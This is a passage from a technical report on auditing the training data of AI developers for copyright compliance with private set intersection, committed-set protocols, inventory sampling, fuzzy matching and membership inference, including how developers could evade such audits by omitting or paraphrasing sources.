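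The ICO suggests considering differential privacy, which adds random noise to a result so that adding or removing one item barely affects it. This would defeat the trick of removing one novel. A publisher could still use a noisy count to estimate a licence fee, since the difference between 5,000 and 5,003 matters little. But containment and exclusion tests need exact answers. A developer with 8,000 sources passes only if all of them are approved, and noise makes 8,000 indistinguishable from 7,997.

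Even an exact count may not give the publisher enough information, because neither side learns which titles matched. The publisher can't bring a court case with only a count of 100 titles, or notice that twenty of them are old editions whose copyright has expired. The developer can't correct a mistake either. A reasonable compromise would be to report the count first and release the titles only if a court or regulator asked for them.

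### How California matches deletion requests

California already compares a state list with hundreds of private databases. The state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, runs the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which lets residents tell every registered data broker to delete their personal information. Data brokers are companies that collect and sell information about people who never gave it to them directly. DROP covers over 600 brokers, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026).

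Goel and colleagues had suggested PSI for this purpose, before it was clear how the state would do the matching. The agency chose something simpler. Under CalPrivacy's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, the regulations in force since January 2026, the process has four steps:

1. A resident proves that they live in California and enters identifiers such as an email address or phone number. The platform hashes them.
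2. At least every 45 days, each broker downloads the hashed lists that correspond to the kinds of data it holds.
3. The broker puts its own records into the same format, hashes them and looks for matches.
4. It deletes the matching people's data, apart from some exemptions, and reports what it did about each request.

The residency check limits who can put entries on the list, which is a small part of what a judge does in authorised PSI. But steps 2 and 3 amount to swapping hashes, the method PSI was designed to replace. The slides in CalPrivacy's *DROP for Data Brokers* (2026) show a standard public hash function, SHA-256, with no secret key. One of the six lists contains only phone numbers. A laptop could hash all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers in a few hours, so a broker could recover every number on that list, including those of people it had no data on.

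Later downloads contain only new or changed requests, and a separate file lists the ones to remove. A broker can therefore see which entries were added or removed since its last download, much as a publisher could by comparing two audits.

The agency relies on law to prevent abuse. Brokers may use the lists only to comply with the deletion law, and may not sell or share the information in them. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Update to Informative Digest* (2025), CalPrivacy noted that commenters had suggested alternatives to hashing, but it judged hashing to be widely used, secure and accessible. A practical argument for hashing is that brokers must keep unmatched entries and check newly collected records against them before selling anything. PSI would hide those entries, so a broker would have to run the protocol again for each new batch of records.

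The platform shows that a regulator can run comparisons on this scale. Tobin (2026) reports in *The Fine Print* that the agency announced on 24 November that over 600,000 Californians had used DROP, with an average of more than 200 deletions each. Tobin points out that an earlier release described profiles as "reported deleted", because the figures come from the brokers. Until independent audits of the brokers begin in 2028, a broker that reports "record not found" is mostly taken at its word, although failing to delete someone's data can cost it $200 per person per day.

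A copyright regulator could copy this design by sending every developer a hashed list of works and asking for a report on each one. Developers would have less to fear from guessing than they do with PSI, because the regulator would see only their reports. But developers would carry out the search themselves, and they could largely decode the rights-holders' lists. PSI lets the regulator calculate the result and keeps the rights-holders' unmatched titles hidden, but the developer has to accept that the receiver might enter guesses, and needs a judge to prevent this.

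## Sources left off the declared list

In authorised PSI, a judge refuses to sign titles that a publisher doesn't own, which stops the publisher from adding them. A developer is tempted to leave sources out instead, and the judge can't prevent this by refusing to sign because the missing titles are never submitted.

### What the security definition allows

Cryptographers use an imaginary trusted third party as a benchmark. Its written specification, called an ideal functionality, sets out what each party may submit and what each gets back.

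In the functionality that Ling and colleagues define for their multi-party protocol, the third party works as follows:

1. It takes each honest party's list, which may have up to n items.
2. It takes whatever set a dishonest party chooses to submit, up to a looser limit of n′ items.
3. It lets a dishonest sender cut its set down to any part of what it submitted.
4. It sends the items common to all the final sets to the receiver alone, unless a dishonest party stops the run first.

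Step 2 doesn't require the submitted set to match the data the party really has. The definition allows a developer that trained on eight sources to submit only six, and the protocol then computes the correct answer for those six. A human auditor whom everyone trusted would reach the same wrong conclusion about the training data from the same list. Better encryption can't fix this, because the missing sources never enter the computation.

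The definition does stop a developer from reacting to the result. A dishonest sender must choose which items to leave out in step 3, before the receiver learns anything, and it never finds out which items matched. But a developer rarely needs to see the matches before deciding what to hide, because it generally knows which sources it has no licence for.

### How omission affects each claim

In the earlier four-list example, the developer declared eight sources, a to h, and the regulator had approved all of them except f and h. Suppose the developer trained on exactly those eight. If the developer drops f and h from the list, the training corpus stays the same but the results change.

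| Claim | True of the corpus? | Result with all eight sources | Result without f and h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything used is on the approved list | No | 6 of 8 match: fails | 6 of 6 match: passes |
| Everything used is licensed | No | 6 of 8 match: fails | 5 of 6 match: fails |
| The developer used neither h nor z | No | 1 match: fails | No matches: passes |
| The developer used a and f | Yes | 2 of 2 match: passes | 1 of 2 match: fails |

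The licence test still fails because nobody licensed g, which remains on the list.

Leaving sources off the list can make false containment and exclusion claims pass, but it can only make an inclusion claim fail. An auditor who suspects that a list is incomplete can therefore still rely on some results. If the developer declares an unapproved source, the containment test fails, and adding the missing sources wouldn't change that. The auditor can rely on this failure as long as the developer hasn't invented entries. A pass is much weaker evidence, because a complete list might fail. For inclusion claims, the auditor can rely on a pass rather than a failure.

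A failed inclusion test can still save the developer money. If a publisher charges £200 for each title used and the developer leaves 500 of those titles off its list, it avoids paying the publisher £100,000.

An empty list passes every containment and exclusion test. A regulator would notice an empty list, but might not notice that a list of 8,000 sources leaves out ten. The regulator could add up the sizes of the declared sources and compare the total with a reliable figure for the amount of data used in training, if it had one. This would catch only large omissions. The publisher's 13,000 titles, at 100,000 words each, would come to about 1.7 billion tokens, or roughly 0.01% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

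### Holding the developer to one list

Sun, Katz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Actively Secure Private Set Intersection in the Client-Server Setting* that even a secure protocol doesn't stop a dishonest server from changing its list between runs.

Private Intersection over Committed Sets (PICS), which Goel and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2026, limits omissions in two-party comparisons. Each party publishes a 32-byte commitment to its list and can then reuse the list with many partners. The receiver must use exactly the list it committed to. The sender can't add to its committed list but can leave items out of the comparison.

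The difference comes from how PICS checks each side. The receiver commits to the store it will use in the VOLE-PSI protocol. During the run, the sender treats the receiver's rows of numbers as polynomials and tests them at a random point. Different polynomials agree at only a few points, so a receiver that changed its store would almost certainly fail the test.

The sender commits to a hash of each item combined with a random number. When an item matches, the receiver recovers that random number and checks that the hash was in the commitment. The receiver can't check items that didn't match, so it can't tell whether the sender withheld some of them.

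For lists of about 65,000 to 17 million items, PICS sends 1.57 to 2.04 times as much data as VOLE-PSI, the protocol it is built on, and takes 1.22 to 1.98 times as long. For two lists of about a million items each, PICS sends 144 megabytes instead of 76 and takes 29.9 seconds instead of 21.5 on a local network.

The developer should be the sender in most audits. Making it the receiver would be better for holding it to its list, but everyone else would then have to trust its account of the result.

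The weaker guarantee on the sender is enough for a containment test, because the receiver also learns how many items the sender committed to. Withholding items after the commitment can therefore only hurt the developer. If the developer commits to eight sources and withholds two, the regulator sees at most six matches out of eight and fails the developer.

In an exclusion test, the developer wants no matches, so it could benefit from withholding an item. The protocol designed by Sun and colleagues suits this test better. The developer, as the server, publishes an encoded version of its list once. Each publisher then asks the developer for labels for its own titles and looks for those labels in the encoded list. The publisher can verify the labels with the developer's public key, so the developer can't hide a match by sending false ones. The developer can refuse to take part, but the publisher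 would know.

This works well when the publisher's list is short. In a test with 100 million items on the server and 1,000 on the client, the server's encoded list took 800 megabytes. Each comparison of the client's 1,000 items took another 60 megabytes and less than five seconds. At that rate, a publisher with 13,000 titles would need about 780 megabytes for each comparison. For two lists of a million items, Goel and colleagues estimate that the protocol would send 45 gigabytes.

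*Committed Vector Oblivious Linear Evaluation and Its Applications* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to reuse a committed list with several partners. Goel and colleagues estimate that it is about eight times faster than PICS for a million items on a local network. However, it binds only the receiver to its list, so it would not bind a developer acting as the sender.

An audit with several licensors needs a multi-party protocol. Gong, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Private Set Intersection*, combine one with Merkle trees, which commit to a list by hashing its items together in stages. They write that their definition of integrity means all participants use the data they actually hold. But the formal definition compares a party's input only with the set it announced, so it doesn't cover anything the party left out.

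The construction is also weaker than PICS. The parties check each other's proofs and then run the comparison as a separate step, which doesn't check that they enter the same items, so a party could prove one list and enter another. The proofs also contain hashes of the items, so the recipients could guess items and check them against the hashes. For now, a regulator would do better to pool the licensors' lists and then run PICS with the developer, although the regulator would see the pooled catalogue.

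### Why a committed list may still be incomplete

A developer that omits a source before committing will pass every consistency check, because it will use the same incomplete list each time. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that PICS doesn't guarantee that the committed sets are valid, and suggest additional safeguards such as audits by governments or non-profits.

An early commitment still helps. If a publisher complains in March and the developer commits to its list in April, the developer has had a month to remove that publisher's books from it. If it had committed on the day it released the model, it could have omitted only the sources it already expected to cause trouble. A 32-byte commitment would fit easily into the training-data summaries that developers must publish in the EU and California.

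Developers also add sources over time. Goel and colleagues describe an extension in which a party commits to a longer list and proves that the new list contains everything on the old one. A regulator could require this proof for each new version of a model, so the developer couldn't quietly remove a source from its record. If the developer had stopped using a source, it could record the end date separately.

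A mistake can have the same effect as a deliberate omission. A developer might list a public dataset by name without knowing that it contains a library of pirated books, so the books would be left off the declared list.

### Sampling an independent inventory

To find omissions, an auditor needs a record of the training data that doesn't depend on the declared list. With such an inventory, the auditor can pick items at random and check whether the developer declared them. If a fraction p of the inventory is undeclared, a sample of k items contains at least one undeclared item with probability

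1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a fraction p of the inventory is undeclared, the chance that k randomly sampled items are all declared is (1 − p)ᵏ. If 1% is undeclared and the auditor samples 300 items, the chance of finding at least one undeclared item is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Undeclared share of the inventory | Sample of 30 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
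| 1% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

The required sample size barely depends on the size of the inventory, so 300 items are about as informative for ten billion documents as for a hundred thousand. If the auditor finds nothing undeclared among 300 items, the undeclared share is probably below 1%, but in an inventory of ten billion that could still mean nearly 100 million documents.

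The auditor should also consider sampling by token instead of by document, which makes long documents more likely to be picked. Suppose a corpus has ten billion documents and 15 trillion tokens, and the developer left out a library of 200,000 pirated books. The books are only 0.002% of the documents, so the auditor would need to sample about 150,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding one. At 130,000 tokens each, however, the books make up about 0.17% of the tokens. If the auditor picks random tokens and looks up the documents they came from, about 1,700 tokens give the same chance.

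The auditor can check the sample without seeing the rest of the declared list. In PICS, a developer that committed as the sender can prove that an item is on its list by revealing the item's random number and the hashes that link it to the 32-byte commitment. For a list of a million items, each proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, so 300 proofs would total less than 200 kilobytes. If the developer can't produce a proof for an item, the auditor can ask why.

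The developer may have a good reason for leaving an item off its list. It might have collected the document but filtered it out before training, in which case its filtering records should show this. A regulator should therefore treat an undeclared item as a reason to investigate.

### Where an inventory could come from

No single record is likely to cover every source. The most useful records are those that someone other than the developer holds, or that the developer created for another purpose before the audit began.

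| Record | Who has it | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-server logs | The publisher | Which pages the developer's crawler requested, and when | Copies from archives or other websites |
| Crawl logs | The developer | Which addresses its crawler visited | Datasets the developer bought or downloaded whole |
| Storage records | The developer or its cloud provider | Names, sizes and dates of files | Whether the developer trained on them |
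| Licence invoices | The developer and its suppliers | Which datasets the developer paid for | Anything it took without paying |
| Training configuration files | The developer | Which datasets a training run loaded | What those datasets contain |

A regulator can check the declared list against suppliers' copies of their invoices, which are hard for the developer to alter. If suppliers billed the developer for 40 datasets and only 37 are on the list, the regulator has a reason to doubt the rest of it. This check can't detect pirated books, the omissions that rights-holders care about most, because there are no invoices for them.

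Comparing two records can give a rough estimate of how many websites are missing from both. Suppose 900 websites appear in the crawl logs, 800 appear in the storage records, and 720 appear in both. The crawl logs therefore cover 90% of the websites in the storage records (720 of 800). If they also cover 90% of all the websites, the total is about 1,000. The two records together contain 980, so about 20 are probably missing from both.

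Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that a source missing from one record is no more likely to be missing from the other, but a developer that wanted to hide a website might have deleted both its files and its log entries. The estimate would then be too low, so a regulator should treat it as a minimum.

### How far other checks narrow the gap

A proof of training would be the most effective check for undeclared sources. If the developer left out a source it had trained on, the declared data would not produce the model's weights, so a proof computed honestly from that data would not be valid. Such proofs are currently practical only for small models and some fine-tuning.

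Membership inference works on much larger models. It detects collections better than single texts, so a known library of pirated books is a more promising target than one omitted novel.

Inspectors don't need to suspect a particular source first. They could also build the inventory that sampling requires, as long as the developer couldn't choose which records they saw.

Legal penalties discourage omission only if the developer expects to lose more by hiding a source than by declaring it. Suppose declaring a pirated library would cost a developer €1 billion in damages. If it omits the library and a regulator finds out, it pays the damages plus a fine of €300 million. That would be the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion if the regulator could fine it at the rate in the EU's AI Act. If the probability of detection is q, omission costs q × €1.3 billion on average, so declaring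 the library is cheaper only if q is above 77%.

Making honest disclosure cheaper could help more than raising the fine. Under Matulionyte's proposal, a developer that made reasonable efforts to clear rights and disclose its data might owe only licence fees for the works it missed. If those fees came to €200 million, honest disclosure would be cheaper than concealment whenever the chance of detection was above 15%. A random sample of 300 items reaches a 15% chance if about 0.06% of the inventory is undeclared, and a 77% chance if about 0.5% is. A developer that knowingly used pirated books would probably not qualify for the lower cost, so the regulator would still need a high chance of detection or a much larger fine in that case.

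## Sources rewritten before training

Exact private set intersection (PSI) can miss a publisher's text even when the developer declares every document in its training corpus, because the two sides may hold different versions of the same text. Changing one character produces a different hash, so exact PSI finds no match whether the developer removed a page number or had a language model rewrite the whole book.

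### Ordinary processing and deliberate rewriting

Every developer changes text before training on it. Some also train on paraphrases, translations or synthetic text, which a model writes from a source.

| Change | Example | Does the document's hash still match? | How many five-word sequences survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Removing menus and page numbers | No | Nearly all |
| Splitting | Cutting a 100,000-word novel into 50 pieces | No | 99.8% |
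| Tokenising | Replacing words with numbers | Only after converting them back | All, after converting them back |
| Deduplication | Keeping one of several copies | Only if the copies were identical | Nearly all, but perhaps under another source's name |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a news article | No | Few |
| Translation | Turning an English novel into French | No | Almost none |
| Synthetic text | Writing exam questions from a textbook | No | Few or none |

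The first four changes can make an honest developer look dishonest. Most do so by breaking the match, but deduplication does so by removing sources from the declared list. If a developer collects the same article from a newspaper and a news aggregator and keeps only the aggregator's copy, the newspaper's web address disappears from the list even though its article is still in the corpus.

The parties can prevent many false mismatches by hashing each file before the developer processes it, or by agreeing to remove punctuation and capitalization before hashing, but neither step helps with a paraphrase.

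### Measuring how much two texts share

A more tolerant test breaks each text into short overlapping sequences and counts how many the two texts share. A 100-word text has 96 five-word sequences, because a sequence can start at any of the first 96 words. If someone changes one word in the middle, the five sequences containing it change and the other 91 stay the same. The two versions have 101 distinct sequences between them: 91 shared, five only in the original and five only in the new version. Their similarity is 91/101, or 0.90. This measure is called Jaccard similarity:

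J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Ten well-separated word changes alter 50 sequences, leaving 46 shared out of 146. The similarity is therefore only 0.32, although nine words in ten are the same. A person comparing the two versions would see at once that one came from the other.

Jaccard similarity also understates copying when one text is much longer than the other. If a 1,000-word article quotes a 100-word text in full, only 96 of the article's 996 five-word sequences come from the quotation, so the similarity is 0.10. Dividing the number of shared sequences by the shorter text's total of 96 gives 1, which is more useful for finding excerpts.

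### Choosing a threshold

The auditor has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match. A threshold of 0.8 might catch a copy with one change but miss a copy with ten. A threshold of 0.3 might catch both, but it may also match two contracts that different law firms wrote from the same template.

Like a broad identifier such as a domain, a loose threshold makes exclusion tests too strict and containment tests too lenient.

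Even very rare errors add up over a large corpus. Suppose a test wrongly matches one in a billion pairs of unrelated texts. Comparing 13,000 books with ten billion documents takes 130 trillion comparisons, so the publisher would get about 130,000 false matches. *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) reports this problem in an earlier protocol that compares only samples of each item. That protocol wrongly matched 0.0015% of random pairs, which comes to 1.5 false matches for every item searched against a database of 100,000.

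### How fuzzy PSI works

Fuzzy PSI finds items within a fixed distance of each other without revealing the other items. Freedman and colleagues introduced the problem in 2004, but most practical protocols are recent.

The parties first have to convert their items into a form that lets them measure the distance between any two. For strings of bits, the usual measure is Hamming distance, the number of positions where two strings differ. Distance between lists of numbers can be measured in several ways. The points (10, 40) and (12, 43) differ by at most 3 in any coordinate, by 5 in total, and by about 3.6 in a straight line.

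Comparing every pair takes too long for large lists, since two lists of 262,144 items each have almost 69 billion pairs. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual two-stage solution. A coarse mapping first gives every item an identifier, so that any two items close enough to match get the same one. The parties then check the exact distance only for pairs with the same identifier.

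Suppose the developer has the point (10, 40) and the threshold is 3 in each coordinate. It assigns the random label 5 to every first coordinate from 7 to 13, and the label 8 to every second coordinate from 37 to 43. The publisher's point (12, 38) gets both labels, so its total is 13, the same as the developer's point. The point (12, 90) gets the 5 and an unrelated number, so its total almost certainly differs. In the real protocol, both parties assign labels and neither sees the other's, because a label shared by two of the publisher's points would reveal roughly where one of the developer's points lies.

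The mapping works only if each party's own items are far enough apart. Otherwise, the ranges around neighbouring items overlap and their labels get mixed up. *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two common assumptions. The "apart" assumption requires any two items on a party's list to be more than a certain distance from each other, and that distance is at least twice the threshold. The stricter "separate" assumption requires each item to have at least one coordinate in which it is more than twice the threshold from every other item on the list.

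*Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes an even stricter assumption for items with many coordinates, requiring this spacing in every coordinate. The table compares its results with those of Yang and colleagues and with those of xDup, the system Rausch and colleagues designed.

| Protocol | Items | Size of each item | Threshold | Time | Data sent | Required spacing |
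|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | 262,144 per party | 8 numbers | 1,024 | 385 s | 6.5 GB | Apart |
| Hao and colleagues | 262,144 per party | 64 numbers | 1,024 | 245 s | 13 GB | Separate in every coordinate |
| Yang and colleagues | 65,536 per party | 16 numbers | 32 | 50 s | 5.5 GB | Separate in at least one coordinate |
| Rausch and colleagues | 2,048 against 131,072 | 511 bits | 132 | 179 min (estimate) | 490 GB | None |

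The first three results measure distance as the largest difference in any coordinate, and come from a single server simulating a very fast network. The stricter assumption explains why Hao and colleagues' protocol was faster with 64 coordinates per item than with eight. Under the weaker assumption, the work doubles with each extra coordinate, so 64 would be impractical.

Random points almost always satisfy the "separate" assumption if they have enough coordinates, but texts in a training corpus are not random. A corpus may contain hundreds of slightly different copies of one press release, which violates even the "apart" assumption. The developer could keep one copy from each group, but the publisher's version might be close to a removed copy and too far from the kept one to match. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that suitable spacing is hard to determine for real data, and that nobody has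 measured how much accuracy falls when items are too close.

The protocols in the table are also secure only in the semi-honest model, although xDup offers some protection against dishonest users. Some earlier designs were not secure even in that model. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that a 2025 protocol by Dang and others leaks information about one party's items. A regulator should probably wait for more independent review before relying on any of these protocols in a dispute.

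### How xDup matches people's records

Aid organisations use deduplication to check whether someone has registered with more than one of them. Names may have several spellings and dates of birth may be guesses, so exact matching misses many duplicates. xDup finds likely duplicates without the organisations sharing their records.

Each organisation first converts its own records into strings of 511 bits:

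1. It splits each field into overlapping pairs of characters. "Maria" becomes Ma, ar, ri and ia. It labels each pair with its field, so that a pair in a first name can't match one in a surname.
2. It applies a technique called MinHash, which works like a shuffled deck with one card for every possible pair. The organisation turns over cards until it reaches a pair that is in the record, then reduces that card to a 0 or a 1.
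3. It repeats this with 511 differently shuffled decks. All the organisations use the same decks in the same order.

For each deck, the probability that two records stop at the same card equals their Jaccard similarity, J. If they stop at different cards, their bits still agree half the time by chance. The expected number of differing bits is therefore 511 × (1 − J)/2. xDup treats two records as a possible match if they differ in at most 132 bits, the number expected at a similarity of about 0.48.

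If the same method used five-word sequences, the 100-word text with one change would differ from the original in about 25 bits and would match. The version with ten changes would differ in about 175 bits, too many to match under xDup's threshold.

xDup then counts the differing bits privately using oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers several messages and a receiver gets one of them. The sender doesn't learn which message the receiver got, and the receiver learns nothing about the others.

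Suppose a publisher has the string 1011 and a developer has 1001. For each position, the developer picks a random number and offers two messages, one for each bit the publisher might have. The publisher receives the random number if its bit matches the developer's, and that number plus one if the bits differ. With the random numbers 3, 5, 2 and 4, the publisher receives 3, 5, 3 and 4. Its total is 15 and the developer's is 14, so the strings differ in one position. The developer then works out "match" or "no match" for every total the publisher could have, and the publisher receives the answer for its own total by another oblivious transfer, without either party seeing the other's total. The real protocol also uses remainders so that the numbers look random.

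Field offices often have poor internet connections, so xDup moves this work to two servers at the headquarters of different organisations. Each server holds a random-looking share of every bit string, and neither can read the strings unless the two collude. In a training-data audit, this arrangement would let a publisher search the developer's list while the developer was offline, which would answer one of Sharma's objections to PSI.

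Rausch and colleagues tested the bit strings on North Carolina voter records, adding invented parents' names and realistic errors. In a search of 131,072 records, the method missed 0.57% of duplicates and wrongly flagged 0.098% of people who had none. With strings of about the same length, a stricter limit of 32 differing bits would miss over 73% of duplicates, and a limit of 16 would miss over 90%.

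### What would have to change for long texts

Pairs of letters work for matching names, but any two English novels contain nearly all the common pairs, so an auditor would need to compare sequences of several words instead. These longer sequences should also produce fewer false matches than surnames, which strangers can share, because two unrelated novels have very few five-word sequences in common.

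The false-match rate would still have to be much lower than for people. In xDup, a search of the whole database has a 0.098% chance of giving at least one false match, or about seven in a billion for each pair of records. At that rate, searching ten billion documents would produce about 75 false matches for every title.

A single bit string for a whole book also wouldn't reveal a copied chapter. To detect one, both sides would have to split their texts into overlapping passages, which would add comparisons because xDup compares every pair. The 179-minute run covers about 268 million pairs. Even with one string per text, comparing 13,000 books with ten billion documents would take about 165 years at that speed and send about 240 petabytes of data. More computers would shorten the time but not reduce the amount of data sent.

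An auditor could avoid comparing every pair by combining MinHash with ordinary PSI. Rausch and colleagues tested this approach, which Adir and others proposed. Each party gives every item, say, 100 fingerprints, each made from r MinHash values. Two items match if they share at least one fingerprint, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − Jʳ)¹⁰⁰

If r is 5, the text with one changed word is almost certain to match, and the text with ten changes has a 27% chance of matching. If r is 10, the chance for the text with ten changes falls to 0.1%. On the voter records, the best version of this method found 86.5% of duplicates, while xDup found 99.4% at the same target for false matches.

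For a large corpus, losing some accuracy may be worthwhile, because ordinary PSI is fast and some versions protect against cheating. But 100 fingerprints per document would turn ten billion documents into a trillion items. The 15-party comparison would then take about five months, instead of about 35 hours with exact hashes.

xDup also depends on two safeguards that a training-data audit might lack. Rausch and colleagues assume that people register honestly, and say matching of this kind is inappropriate if they can lie without being detected. In an audit, the developer would calculate its own bit strings, and nothing in the protocol shows that they came from its documents. The aid organisations also send possible duplicates to a committee that compares the full records. An audit would need someone with permission to read both texts, at least for the matches.

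Fuzzy matching also helps a publisher guess what the developer has, since a nearly correct guess is enough. A judge would therefore have to authorise the publisher's actual texts, because a publisher with only its titles authorised could enter other texts under those titles.

### Similarity and use

Text distance measures how alike two texts are, but not whether one was derived from the other. Two journalists at the same football match may independently write very similar reports. A French translation of an English novel shares almost no five-word sequences with the original, even though every sentence depends on it.

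Software that compares meaning could find some translations and paraphrases. It converts each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. These lists often have hundreds of numbers, many more than the 64 in Hao and colleagues' largest tests. Comparing meaning would also make the two football reports look even more alike.

A court has to decide, or a contract has to specify, whether a rewritten text counts as use of the original. Copyright protects the way a work expresses its ideas, but not the ideas or facts. A translation of a novel normally needs the author's permission, while a new article reporting the same facts as a newspaper story may not. If a developer trains only on a paraphrase of a novel, the statement "this novel is not in our corpus" may be literally true, even though the developer copied the novel to make the paraphrase.

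A licence could settle much of this in advance by stating whether "use" includes paraphrases, translations and text generated from the work. The parties could then decide what to look for in an audit. Without a definition, a regulator and a developer could disagree about what a match proves.

### Membership tests on paraphrased text

An auditor can also use membership inference to look for traces of the original text in the model, but paraphrasing weakens this evidence. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute with three parties. A prosecutor claims that a developer trained a model on a certain text and tests the model for traces of it. The developer may have paraphrased the text before training. A judge has to decide without seeing the training data.

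Ertan and colleagues argue that a reliable test should give nearly the same score for a text and for a paraphrase with the same meaning. If A is the test's score, x the text, T(x) the paraphrase and ε a small allowance, they require

|A(x) − A(T(x))| < ε

Ertan and colleagues evaluated nine membership inference tests on texts from five sources, including Wikipedia, arXiv and PubMed. They fine-tuned some copies of Llama-3.2-3B on the original texts and others on paraphrases by three language models, then used the original texts to test every copy. The tests detected training on the originals, but their performance fell sharply when a copy had been fine-tuned only on paraphrases, though some signal remained in certain fine-tuning setups. They conclude that membership inference is not enough by itself for a copyright audit.

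That conclusion depends partly on what the prosecutor is trying to prove. The models trained on paraphrases never saw the original wording, so a test that finds no trace of it is correct in a narrow sense. It is wrong only if training on a paraphrase counts as training on the original. The result mainly concerns missed cases, so it gives a developer no new reason to dismiss a positive finding, although comparable unseen texts are still hard to find.

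The assumption that the judge can't see the data is often too pessimistic, as the inspection at OpenAI shows. Ertan and colleagues themselves note that the ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and the company's admissions, without technical analysis of the model. Processing records could show that a developer paraphrased a book even if no test of the model could.

### Testing for a whole dataset's style

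An auditor can check whether a model's answers resemble a whole dataset instead of looking for particular texts. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, argue that a developer who disguises a valuable dataset still has to preserve what makes it valuable. A model trained on the disguised version may therefore keep the dataset's combination of content and word choice.

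The method needs only the model's text output. The auditor has the model generate its own questions and answers, because outside prompts could influence the style. The auditor then measures how closely the output matches the owner's dataset in meaning and vocabulary, and uses a statistical test to decide whether the resemblance is too strong for a model that never used the data.

In one example, a developer fine-tunes a model on 7,000 patient-doctor conversations from the website HealthCareMagic but claims to have used only synthetic conversations from ChatGPT. Ordinary membership inference identified the wrong dataset as the training data. A lower score suggests that a dataset was used in training, but after paraphrasing, the real training data averaged 0.411 and the ChatGPT data 0.115. Huang and colleagues think this happened because synthetic conversations are simpler and easier to predict.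 Words typical of HealthCareMagic, such as "query" and "consult", still appeared often in the model's answers. The researchers report that their method outperformed earlier ones on medical and legal data, including when the developer paraphrased the data or used it to train a second model indirectly.

For paraphrased fine-tuning data, this is a clear improvement on testing single texts. But a match in style doesn't identify any particular document, so the auditor also has to rule out other sources with the same style. A model trained on conversations licensed from a similar clinic might give similar answers, and so might one trained on public posts copied from HealthCareMagic.

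The method would probably be much less useful for a publisher's novels. HealthCareMagic's conversations have a common format and supplied all the data for a round of fine-tuning. A publisher's novels come from many authors and would be a tiny fraction of a large corpus, so they would have little effect on the model's general style.

Huang and colleagues also warn that the technique can threaten privacy, because an attacker could use the same fingerprints to learn about the training data. A developer might reasonably object to letting an auditor run unlimited queries on a model fine-tuned on medical conversations.

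### Making rewritten text carry its source's identifier

A regulator could avoid measuring similarity by requiring every derived item to carry the identifier of its source. Each paraphrased passage of a novel would keep the novel's identifier, as would a translation or a set of exam questions based on it. The developer would enter these identifiers in an ordinary PSI, which could again look for exact matches and would take no more work than comparing titles.

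This rule covers paraphrases and translations that fuzzy PSI would miss, and it doesn't count two independent reports of a football match as versions of the same text. But it depends on the developer to label the text honestly, whereas fuzzy PSI compares the texts themselves.

Some synthetic text has no obvious source to name. A developer who asks a model to summarize three articles can list all three, but a bedtime story from the model may draw on anything in its training data. If the developer named the model and its version as the source, someone would have to audit that model too. A regulator would need to decide how far back the labels must trace a text's sources.

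To verify the labels, an auditor would need the original files as well as the derived ones. The developer could commit to both, together with the labels, before training. The auditor could then pick items at random and check each one in a way that suits the change:

- **Cleaning or splitting.** The auditor runs the developer's program on the original and checks that the result has the same hash.
- **Paraphrase or translation.** The auditor compares the result with the original for meaning. Running the model again may not give identical text, even with the same settings.
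- **Text with no declared source.** The auditor asks for the instructions given to the model, or for evidence that a person wrote the text.

The third group needs the most attention. If a developer labels a paraphrase of a pirated novel with the identifier of a licensed novel, the auditor will notice that the two stories differ. But if the developer says a model invented the story, the auditor has no original to compare it with, and might not recognise the false label even if it appears in a random sample.

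If another company ran the rewriting model, its invoices might show more output than the derived text the developer declared. A developer that used its own model would have no such invoices, so the auditor would have to rely on the developer's internal computing logs.
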